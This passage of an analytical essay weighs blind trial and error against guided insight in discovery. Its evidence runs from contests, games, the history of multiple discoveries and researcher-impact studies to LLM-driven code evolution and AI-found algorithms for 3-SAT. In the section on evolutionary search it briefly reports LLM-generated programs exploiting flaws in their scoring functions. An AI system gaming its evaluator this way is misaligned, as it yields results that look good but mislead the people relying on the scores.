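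*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) examined who made the improvements. Of 1,964 participants, 22% took the lead at least once. People who only copied the leader with small changes rarely led, and people who always wrote something very different hardly ever did. The most successful entrants used both approaches. The researchers concluded that flexible people drive progress, but their main analysis didn't adjust for how many entries each person made. Leading entrants submitted ten times as many as the others. Someone who submits many entries has more chances to lead and is also likely to have tried a wider range of approaches, so persistence could explain part of the result.

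However, 8% of the people who took the lead submitted only one entry, so taking the lead didn't depend only on the number of tries. Selection was also imperfect, because people relied partly on reputation even though every score was public. They copied the unsuccessful entries of past leaders more than those of people who had never led, even after the researchers controlled for the scores.

### Recipes for folding proteins

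Foldit is an online game in which players fold a protein into the most stable shape they can find. A protein is a chain of amino acids. If a chain had 100 amino acids and each could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. The game shows a score after each change, which players can use to guide their search.

Firas Khatib and colleagues reported in 2011 on a Foldit feature that let players turn their strategies into "recipes", short programs that carry out a series of moves. Players could share recipes and pass on altered versions. The study covered 721 players, who produced more than 5,400 recipes, two of which became dominant. In University of Washington's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers strategies* (2011), the game's co-creator Seth Cooper said the paper showed how gamers "codified their strategies, shared them and improved them".

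One of the popular recipes, Blue Fuse, closely resembled an algorithm that scientists in the same project had developed over the same period but not yet published. Both repeatedly weaken the repulsion between atoms, let the protein settle, and restore the repulsion. This is a form of problem relaxation, since it temporarily ignores the rule that atoms can't overlap. National Geographic's *Computer gamers develop problem-solving algorithm that beats scientists’ best efforts* reported that Blue Fuse was the better and more efficient of the two.

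It is hard to say how much better than chance the players did. There are about 10¹³ possible recipes of ten commands, each chosen from a menu of 20, and players wrote only 5,400. But nobody knows how many of the possible recipes would work as well as Blue Fuse. If one in a thousand did, writing recipes at random and scoring them reliably would have been enough to find one. The scientists discovered nearly the same method themselves, which may mean that both groups understood something about proteins, or that the method was fairly easy to find with the tools they shared, since Foldit runs on the scientists' software.

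The recipes do at least show people improving how they search as well as their solutions. A player who downloads Blue Fuse makes better changes to a new protein without needing to understand why they are better. In that respect, a recipe resembles one of Heyes's cognitive gadgets. It came from a few inventive players and many who copied them, and it improved how everyone came up with changes, but only for folding proteins.

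### The players who did not beat the computer

Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University, once seemed to provide much more dramatic evidence. Players use a beam of light to drag a simulated atom from one place to another quickly, without leaving it sloshing about. Physicists would like to move atoms this way in quantum computers. In 2016 Jacob Sherson and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. According to ScienceNordic, almost 10,000 people had played the game half a million times, and some finished part of it faster than a computer that had tried 100 million times.

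If these numbers had been right, the players would have beaten the computer with 1/200 as many tries. But in 2018 the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple local search, which starts from a random path and improves it bit by bit, found better solutions than any player's. Finding good solutions therefore didn't require the head start that intuition seemed to give the players.

The original comparison was also wrong. Aarhus University told its physicists in an email that the claim that players succeeded where numerical optimisation failed was incorrect. *Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at its authors' request. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*, an error in the team's computer code "means the quantitative results reported are not valid". An outside researcher had pointed out the error. In ScienceAtHome's *A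 mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team explained the mistake and argued that the players' efforts had not been wasted.

The 100 million failures were caused by the computer code, though they had seemed to show that the problem was extremely hard. A program's failure is weak evidence that a problem is hard, or that people can do what computers can't, unless other people have tried other programs. On the travelling salesman problem, people come close to the best programs on small maps, but *Supervised learning from human performance* notes that modern programs can produce routes through networks with billions of points.

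Although the players lost to a program, they almost certainly did much better than blind guessing. If the beam can be in ten positions at each of 50 moments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible paths, and nearly all of them are so jerky that they would leave the atom sloshing. The players averaged about 50 games each, yet some found good paths. Sels suggested that this was because the fastest way to move the atom depends mostly on ordinary mechanics, much like carrying a full glass of water without spilling it, and people have had plenty of practice at that.

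## The record of science and invention

Game servers can record every move a player makes, but scientists mostly publish what worked, so the historical record seldom shows how many attempts a discovery took. But it covers much harder problems than packing a knapsack, and researchers have found indirect ways to tell how much of the work individuals did and how much they owed to the people around them.

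### Discoveries made more than once

In February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such discoveries multiples. They are the best-known evidence that discovery is the work of a whole society, because if one discoverer had died in infancy, someone else would apparently have made the discovery.

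In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by two or more people. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had already argued this from the history of genetics. Gregor Mendel worked out his laws of inheritance by 1865, but they had little impact until three scientists rediscovered them within a few weeks of each other in 1900. *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (Simonton, 2018) quotes Kroeber's verdict that the laws "infallibly must have been discovered then". In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries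 are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made.

Multiples, in which several people make the same discovery at about the same time, are evidence against brute-force search. If three blind searchers were equally likely to succeed in any month of the 35 years after Mendel, the chance of all three succeeding in the same month would be about 1 in 176,000. The three who rediscovered his work were not entirely independent, since one paper hastened the publication of another. Still, something was guiding them all towards the same answer at the same time. It could have been the biology they had all learned or the way they reasoned about it, and the coincidence alone isn't enough to determine which.

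The discovery of Neptune makes it easier to separate the two explanations. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unknown planet must be from its pull on Uranus. An astronomer in Berlin searched where Le Verrier told him to and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted position. The planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, so a random guess along it would come that close about one time in 180. Adams and Le Verrier relied on Newton's mechanics and on decades of other people's observations, but nobody had ever found a planet by calculation, so they had no successful example to copy. They were also somewhat lucky, because both assumed that the planet was much farther from the Sun than it is. Neptune is a standard example of multiple discovery, but it is also good evidence that a well-taught individual can solve a new kind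 of problem in very few tries.

Multiple independent discoveries of the same thing show that discoverers are replaceable, but not that they contribute little. Merton (1963) accepted this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he described a scientific genius as the "functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". In about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers, he found at least 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, had also made.

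### How inevitable discoveries are

Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery in detail. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance would produce much the same pattern. If 1,000 discoveries are within reach and 1,000 people each make one at random, the chance that exactly k people make a particular discovery is about e⁻¹/k!.

| Number of independent discoverers | Cases found by Merton and Barber | Cases expected by chance |
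|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

By the same formula, 368 of the 1,000 discoveries would have a single discoverer, and another 368 would have none. We should therefore expect a list of multiples as long as Merton's even if people missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. Simonton, who has used similar models, denies that multiples are evidence of social determinism. However, the model doesn't explain how the discoveries came within reach, and most of the search takes place at that stage.

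Lists of famous cases also exaggerate how often people independently make the same discovery. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, reviews studies that include ordinary research. In structural biology, where teams deposit results in a confidential database before publication, more than one team had independently solved about 2.9% of protein structures. A 1966 survey of American academics implies that rivals beat them to publication on about 2.5% of projects. Among 6.3 million successful US patent applications, there were only 1,329 formal disputes (0.02%) over who had invented something first.

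In Price's model, a rate of 2.9% means that each discovery within reach has only about 0.06 discoverers on average. For every discovery somebody made, about 17 equally accessible ones would have gone unmade. This reading is too literal, because scientists avoid problems they know others are working on, but it does suggest that for most discoveries, nobody else was about to make them.

Important discoveries are more likely to be made by several teams. Proteins that several teams solved went on to receive 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculated that if somebody else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, it will more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years. If the chance is 10% a year, as it might be for a very promising idea, only 12% of such ideas would still be unpublished by then. This fits the table, in which discoveries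 with five or more discoverers are more common than chance predicts.

When politics has separated scientists, their work has diverged. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had baffled him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. The details of what people discover evidently depend on who talks to whom, though the big ideas seem to depend on that much less.

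### New combinations of old parts

If inventors mostly recombine what already exists, then earlier inventors did much of the work in any invention. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, measured recombination in US patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Patent examiners use about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each invention new. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had a single code, but today only about 12% do. After about 1870 the supply of new codes slowed sharply, while new combinations kept appearing at the same rate. About 60% of patents combined technologies in a way that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing combination.

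Youn and colleagues concluded that the 40% reuse rate is inconsistent with a random search of the possibilities. There are about 13 billion possible pairs of codes, and the United States had granted fewer than eight million patents by 2010. If inventors had picked pairs at random, fewer than one patent in a thousand would have repeated an earlier pair.

Reusing existing parts is also consistent with cumulative selection. Someone who makes small random changes to a working pump will usually end up with another combination of pump parts. Arthur and Polak's program joined circuits at random, and it too reused the ones that worked. To find out whether inventors choose combinations better than such a program does, we would need to know about failed combinations, and few people patent those. People can also reject some combinations without building them, such as the exploding prosthetics and espresso-making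 toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention.

### More researchers for each improvement

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The paper reports similar declines in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

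Supporters of trial and error across many people can cite the fact that progress now depends on ever larger numbers of researchers. However, very clever people would also need more effort if they had already solved the easier problems. Bloom and his co-authors didn't measure how good anyone's guesses were, so their results fit both accounts.

Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If each doubling had required engineers to get just one more yes-or-no choice right by blind guessing, with no partial success along the way, the work would have grown by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million. It grew by a factor of 18, which is enough for about four more choices. So the engineers either knew a great deal about where to look or could improve the chips one part at a time, and probably both.

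### Olympiad scores and later research

If people succeed only by blind guessing, those who make more attempts should have more successes, but nobody should be consistently better per attempt. Evidence on individual talent is therefore relevant, even though it mostly compares scientists with one another.

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to the test we want. Teenagers from about a hundred countries work alone on six new problems, without books, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life, so a difference of 11 points (one standard deviation) corresponds to roughly a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems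 were the most predictive of later output.

The differences were largest for exceptional achievements. The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics, and Olympiad gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win it as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about 0.2% of contestants became Fields medallists, but the pattern in publications and citations is based on thousands.

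Contestants train for years on old problems and standard tricks, so they bring relevant knowledge to the new ones. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on whether the talent they measured is innate. The contest tests only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the winners could solve other kinds of problems, such as designing a harpoon. It does show that some people can regularly solve new mathematical problems alone in a few hours, and that this ability, or something closely related to it, matters in real research.

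The same study gives strong evidence that surroundings matter. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. This difference is about as large as the one associated with a 13-point gap in scores. Contestants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Perhaps they had trained harder for the contest or preferred better-paid careers, but weaker universities and a shortage of money are likely to be part of the reason.

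Long-term studies of gifted children have found that early ability matters. In 1971 Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which identified children in the top 1% by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a college entrance test. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 that 1,650 of them had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents by about the age of 50. Even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores tended to achieve more. Some of this may come from the encouragement that follows a high score, since the study also helped children get faster teaching.

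### A few people and much of the output

Scientific output is extremely uneven. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb, the number of people who make n contributions is proportional to 1/n². Simonton gives an example in which 100 people have one major success each, 25 have two, 11 have three, and so on up to a single person with ten. Of the 155 people, the 30 with three or more account for about half of all the successes.

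Talent could produce such a pattern, but so could luck or making more attempts. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested these explanations on 2,887 physicists with long careers. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn for work he did after Yale forced him to retire. Physicists apparently don't get better at producing highly cited papers over their careers, which is what we would expect if, as Campbell held, their guesses are partly blind.

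However, the number of papers did not explain the differences between physicists. When the team assumed that everyone's papers drew their citations from the same lottery, the predictions were wrong. They got much better results by writing

impact = Q × p,

where p is a random number drawn afresh for each paper and Q is a fixed number for each scientist. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 would have to write 100 papers for the best one to get about 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 could expect 250 for the best of 100. For most of the physicists, Q stayed about the same throughout their careers.

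Luck still matters a great deal. The team estimates that Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of a paper's citations, which leaves about 82% to luck. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) puts the share of luck lower, at 52% to 56% in 14 scientific fields. In both studies, "luck" includes everything that differs between papers by the same person, so it covers choices of project as well as accidents.

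Q does not necessarily measure talent, either. Sinatra and her co-authors said it could reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that careless citing could produce the same pattern. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so already well-cited papers gather more citations. Citations also depend on which papers other scientists notice, and they are more likely to notice a paper by a well-known scientist. The Olympiad study is more convincing on this point because the judges mark the solutions before any of the contestants has a reputation.

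### What g does and does not explain

Psychologists have an obvious candidate for what the Olympiad winners have more of, called g. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. If g correlates at 0.8 with scores on a vocabulary test and at 0.7 with scores on a puzzle test, and nothing else connects the two tests, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. In most batteries of mental tests, one such factor accounts for roughly 40–50% of the differences between people's scores.

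Because g describes only differences between people, a population of identical people would have no g, however good they were at solving problems. The differences also don't have to come from a general problem-solving mechanism, since the same correlations can arise in several other ways.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation for correlated test scores that doesn't require a general factor. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and that each test uses a random selection of them. Two tests that use fractions p and q of the elements will have a correlation of about √(pq), because some elements are in both selections. If a vocabulary test uses 64% of the elements and a puzzle test uses 49%, the correlation is about 0.56. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, although nothing in the imagined mind corresponds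 to it.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out separate but become correlated by adulthood because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what teachers say about arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of new words. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. In this theory, different tests need different skills, but nearly all of them also need attention and working memory, so someone who can't keep three numbers in mind will do badly on many tests.

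All these theories fit the basic pattern of correlations, so we can't infer from g whether people have a general way of solving problems. Process overlap theory comes closest to implying that they do, since attention and working memory help with almost everything. But attention and working memory might mainly limit how well people use their other skills.

### Do groups have a g of their own?

In a 2010 study, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for something like g in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the differences between groups. That factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence and with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did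 better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one person did most of the talking.

In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the original data and data from later studies, and found little support for the factor. They suspected that some groups had made less effort on every task. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

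Even if Riedl and his co-authors are right, the group factor has the same limitation as g, because it describes how groups differ. A group might score well on every task and still do no better than its members would have done working separately and pooling their best answers. For a group to have general intelligence of its own, its attempts would have to be better than those pooled answers.

### Twenty-seven people and one proof

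In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help prove a theorem on his blog, in an experiment he called Polymath. The theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem, is about a kind of tic-tac-toe on a board with many dimensions. If players fill any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, they can't avoid completing a line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved this in 1991 using advanced methods from another field, but Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

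The first replies came from a professor in Canada, a high-school teacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist. After 37 days, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. By his count, 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments. He had hoped for many more participants, and a handful of professional mathematicians, including him and Tao, did most of the work.

The comments are a rare public record of how people found a proof, including their wrong turns. They contain only a few overall strategies. Gowers had suggested one based on a known result about triangles in networks. The group eventually turned to another, modelled on an earlier proof of a simpler theorem, in which each failure to find a line leads to a smaller, more densely filled board. Even if all 800 comments had been separate blind attempts at the whole proof, they could have covered every combination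 of fewer than ten yes-or-no choices, and the finished proof runs to dozens of pages.

Blind cumulative selection doesn't explain this very well either. An incomplete proof has no score, so the group had to judge whether an idea was promising before anyone could complete it. They were good at this partly because they had all learned the same methods, and the strategy that worked came from other people's research. But they had to adapt that strategy to a problem where no one had made it work.

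Polymath is also one of the better examples of a group that may have been cleverer than its members. Participants regularly repaired each other's half-formed ideas, which often led them to attempts they would not have made alone. But there was no comparison group, and Gowers or Tao might have found the proof without help in a few more months. Several later Polymath projects stalled, and they are much less famous.

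### Problems nobody solved

The same bias affects nearly all of this history, because books about science describe the problems that people solved. Merton noted that when several scientists make the same discovery, we usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. Hindsight makes this worse by "transforming chance into destiny", according to Nautilus, which raises the question of what Darwin and Wallace would have discovered if they hadn't travelled.

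People also choose problems they expect to make progress on. When David Hilbert presented his list of unsolved mathematical problems in 1900, he said a good problem should be hard enough to attract us but not completely out of reach. Over the next century, mathematicians settled about ten of his 23 problems to general satisfaction and made some progress on most of the others. That is an impressive record for a list drawn up in advance, but Hilbert had picked problems he thought people could solve. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for seven problems that many people had already failed to solve, and mathematicians solved one of them in the next 25 years.

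Wanting a solution badly is not enough either. For centuries, sailors needed a way to find their longitude, and governments offered large prizes for one. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how even Newton's theory of the Moon, which might have provided a method, had to wait for better observations and new mathematics. Alchemists tried to turn lead into gold for over a thousand years, but no amount of talent or copying could have helped, because chemical reactions can't turn one element into another.

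This matters for another of Wentworth's claims, that 250 years of progress limit how hard new problems are. The record does limit how hard the *solved* problems can have been. If ten million researchers had each made one serious attempt a week for 250 years, far more than really happened, that would be about 1.3 × 10¹¹ attempts, or 2³⁷. So no step that people found by blind guessing in that time can have needed many more than 37 yes-or-no choices to be right at once, given what they already knew.

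We can extend that limit to new problems only if they resemble the old ones. Imagine 1,000 problems, of which the first takes one blind choice to solve, the second two, and so on up to 1,000. People with 2³⁷ attempts would solve the easiest 37 or so, and their history books would contain no harder problem. From those books they could learn how far their own search reaches, but nothing about the other 963 problems. The last 250 years are also a favourable sample, since progress was far slower through the long Stone Age.

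Wentworth's claim is more plausible for problems that continue a series. The next generation of computer chips will probably be only a little harder to design than the last, and the figures from Bloom and his co-authors give a rough idea of how much harder. If many capable people have worked on a problem for decades without solving it, their failure is the best evidence of its difficulty.

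## Machines that generate and select

Researchers can experiment on a machine in ways they can't on a mathematician. They can swap its generator for a weaker or random one, stop it from reusing its best results, and count every candidate it produces, including the failures. They can't replace a mathematician's ideas with random ones or make her forget each partial success while she keeps working.

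### A language model in place of mutation

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called FunSearch in December 2023. It works much like Lenski's digital evolution, except that a language model writes the changes. A person supplies a rough program for the problem and an evaluator, a second program that scores any solution. FunSearch shows the language model two of the better programs it has stored, the worse one first, and the model writes a possible next version. The evaluator runs the new program, and if it works, FunSearch stores it with its score. The cycle then repeats.

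FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups called islands. Every few hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a program from a better island. As in Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups, this arrangement prevents one early success from taking over the whole search.

The best-known result was about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, on a grid three points wide in every dimension, with no three points on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set contained 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

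FunSearch looked for a short program that ranks 6,561 points. A fixed procedure then added the points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The people who set up the problem had therefore already replaced a hopeless search, through about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of the points, with a much smaller one. Each run still tested about a million programs, and only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, so each success took about 35 million programs, or about 2²⁵.

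DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger language models and can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long. One of its tasks was to improve a program that searches for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 multiplications. After 15 successive changes, the program found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

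AlphaEvolve's developers reported that thousands of samples from the language model were enough, where FunSearch had used millions.

| What wrote the changes | Problem | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits (Lenski and colleagues) | The EQU function | 12 million per population |
| Programmers (Miu and colleagues) | NP-hard contest tasks | 2,500 per contest |
| FunSearch's language model | Cap sets in eight dimensions | About a million per run |
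| AlphaEvolve's language models | Problems in mathematics and computing | Thousands per problem |

The table can't be used to rank the generators because these problems are too different. In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two generators more cleanly. They put between one and five bugs into a working program for the parity of four inputs and counted how often a single change repaired it. With random edits, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and no random edit repaired all five. A language model trained on programmers' past changes to code did noticeably worse only when there were five bugs.

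This experiment illustrates Wentworth's argument on a small scale. Random edits have to get every correction right at once, like the dials on Simon's silent safe, while the language model can recognise bugs. But it learned to do that from code people had written. The experiment therefore shows how much a good generator helps, but not that one can arise without a culture to learn from.

Language models don't always beat random changes, either. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum information from errors. A genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidates without a language model, reached 1,037 on a score for how much information the codes could hold, after 14,000 tests. The language model reached 704 after 213,000 tests. Random search reached about 299, and making that search ten times larger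 had improved its score by a factor of only 1.7.

The ranking changed when the researchers checked how well the codes resisted errors. They measured this by kd²/n, where n physical qubits hold k qubits of information and d is the number of errors needed to corrupt it. At two grid sizes where the language model had failed, the genetic algorithm found working codes, but they scored at most 4.0. The language model's best codes at other sizes scored 8.0, or 12.0 if we include one that splits into smaller codes. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the budgets were unequal and the genetic algorithm received no feedback about d. Still, random variation evidently does well on a simple score that rises in small steps.

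### Taking the loop away

AlphaEvolve's developers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They tested the reduced versions on two tasks, finding multiplication methods and working out how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one version, the language model always received the original program, so it never built on a success. Another version used only a small language model. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that building on partial successes and using a strong generator both helped.

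Comparisons from 2026 suggest a smaller role for the loop. The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested this method and a second one that works in batches. The second method scores each batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and then asks for another batch. With equal budgets, at least one of the two methods matched or beat the purpose-built evolutionary systems in every setting.

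This suggests that refinements such as islands add little. It doesn't prove that accumulation is useless, because the second method also builds on earlier results. In the same paper, changing the space of programs to be searched improved the results, whichever method was used. The people who define the problem usually choose that space, so they deserve some of the credit for these discoveries.

Counting candidates can also be misleading, because some take more computation to produce than others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replays 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks and counts the tokens used, which are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. When evolution and independent sampling produced equal numbers of programs, evolution used about six times as many tokens. With equal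 numbers of tokens, and without programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It led by 23–28% in the other three, all on one task.

On most of these tasks, building on earlier programs helped roughly as much as making six times as many independent tries, a gain of about 2.6 bits. In Simon's safe, the clicks cut the number of tries by a factor of 10¹⁷. The gain on these tasks was probably smaller because a good model's first attempts are already close to the best it can do, which leaves selection little to improve. The flawed scores show that selection keeps whatever the scorer rewards, much as people in the plant experiment kept arrangements that looked nice.

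Independent sampling resembles brute force in that nothing carries over from one try to the next. It works here because the tries are far from blind, so most of the ability on these tasks is in the generator. Wentworth would expect that, but Henrich might too, because the generator was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Training is also a long series of small corrections to the model, so a generator that now needs little selection may be good because of a great deal of earlier selection, as Campbell argued about people.

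Records of individual runs suggest that the loop helps most early in a run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) looked at how programs changed during evolution. On mathematical tasks, taking a program from the middle of a run and adjusting its numerical settings with a standard tuning method often matched or beat the run's final result. The important changes to the program's structure had come early, and much of the later work was tuning. In the terms of the MATLAB contests, an ordinary tuning program could replace many of the tweaks but not the leaps.

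### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need an evaluator that can score partial successes. Mathematical proofs usually have no such score, so they are a better test of whether a machine's ideas are good. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years.

The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT, which consists of a set of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on", and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether the switches can be set to meet every condition at once.

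With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings. Computer scientists had long known better methods than trying them all, and the best took about 1.31ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 2³⁹ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), they hypothesized that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. A clever method might lower the exponent, but never below cn.

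Researchers used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version.

On 26 October both companies published algorithms that beat the limit. Both papers give a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

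where O stands for "at most some constant times". The number that multiplies n now shrinks as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Both algorithms can also count how many settings work.

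The improvement over exhaustive search grows very slowly with the number of switches. If we ignore the constant and use logarithms to base 2, log log n/√log n equals 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 for 2^65,536. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the algorithm's details that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, as Computational Complexity points out, because translating a map of towns into 3-SAT takes too many switches. So the discovery doesn't make exhaustive search any more practical, and the earlier arithmetic about crowds of blind searchers still holds.

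### How much searching the models did

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

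Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, or about a hundred novels. If each serious attempt took 20,000 tokens, the model made 700 attempts, enough to cover every combination of nine yes-or-no choices. If it had a separate idea every 100 tokens, it had 140,000 ideas, enough to cover every combination of 17. An algorithm with a long proof involves many more than 17 such choices, so the model's ideas must have been far better than chance.

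However, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the model made, or whether other runs failed. Hanson's point about Einstein being a lucky draw applies here too. If Anthropic had made a thousand runs of this length and reported only the successful one, luck could have supplied about ten more yes-or-no choices. A million runs could have supplied about twenty. The extra runs would add to the cost of the discovery, but that much luck would still be far too little for blind guessing to succeed. Novaknown's comparison of the two results gives no equivalent figure for OpenAI's search.

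The model might also have succeeded by cumulative selection within a run, improving an idea that partly worked. If so, the selection needed good judgment, because a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. Researchers can read the Polymath project's 800 comments to see which ideas its members dropped. But Anthropic's page describes the algorithm's origin in only three sentences and includes none of the failed attempts.

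The timing also suggests a shared cause, as it did with the rediscovery of Mendel's laws. If two models were each equally likely to succeed on any day of a year, the chance of both succeeding on the same day would be 1 in 365. Both models had learned from much the same literature, and both companies' models may have become good enough at about the same time.

### Getting beyond what people know

Pearson had warned against expecting a clever learner to get far beyond what its society knows. But here a model that had learned from human writing disproved something that hundreds of papers had assumed. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. By 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) appeared, there was also a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.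 In mathematics, at least, a system that learns from its society can go well beyond what that society knows.

Unlike histories of science, OpenAI's October release also included an estimate of the failures. The AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. Like any mathematician, it could not solve new problems at will, but a success rate of several percent on problems that had defeated specialists is very high.

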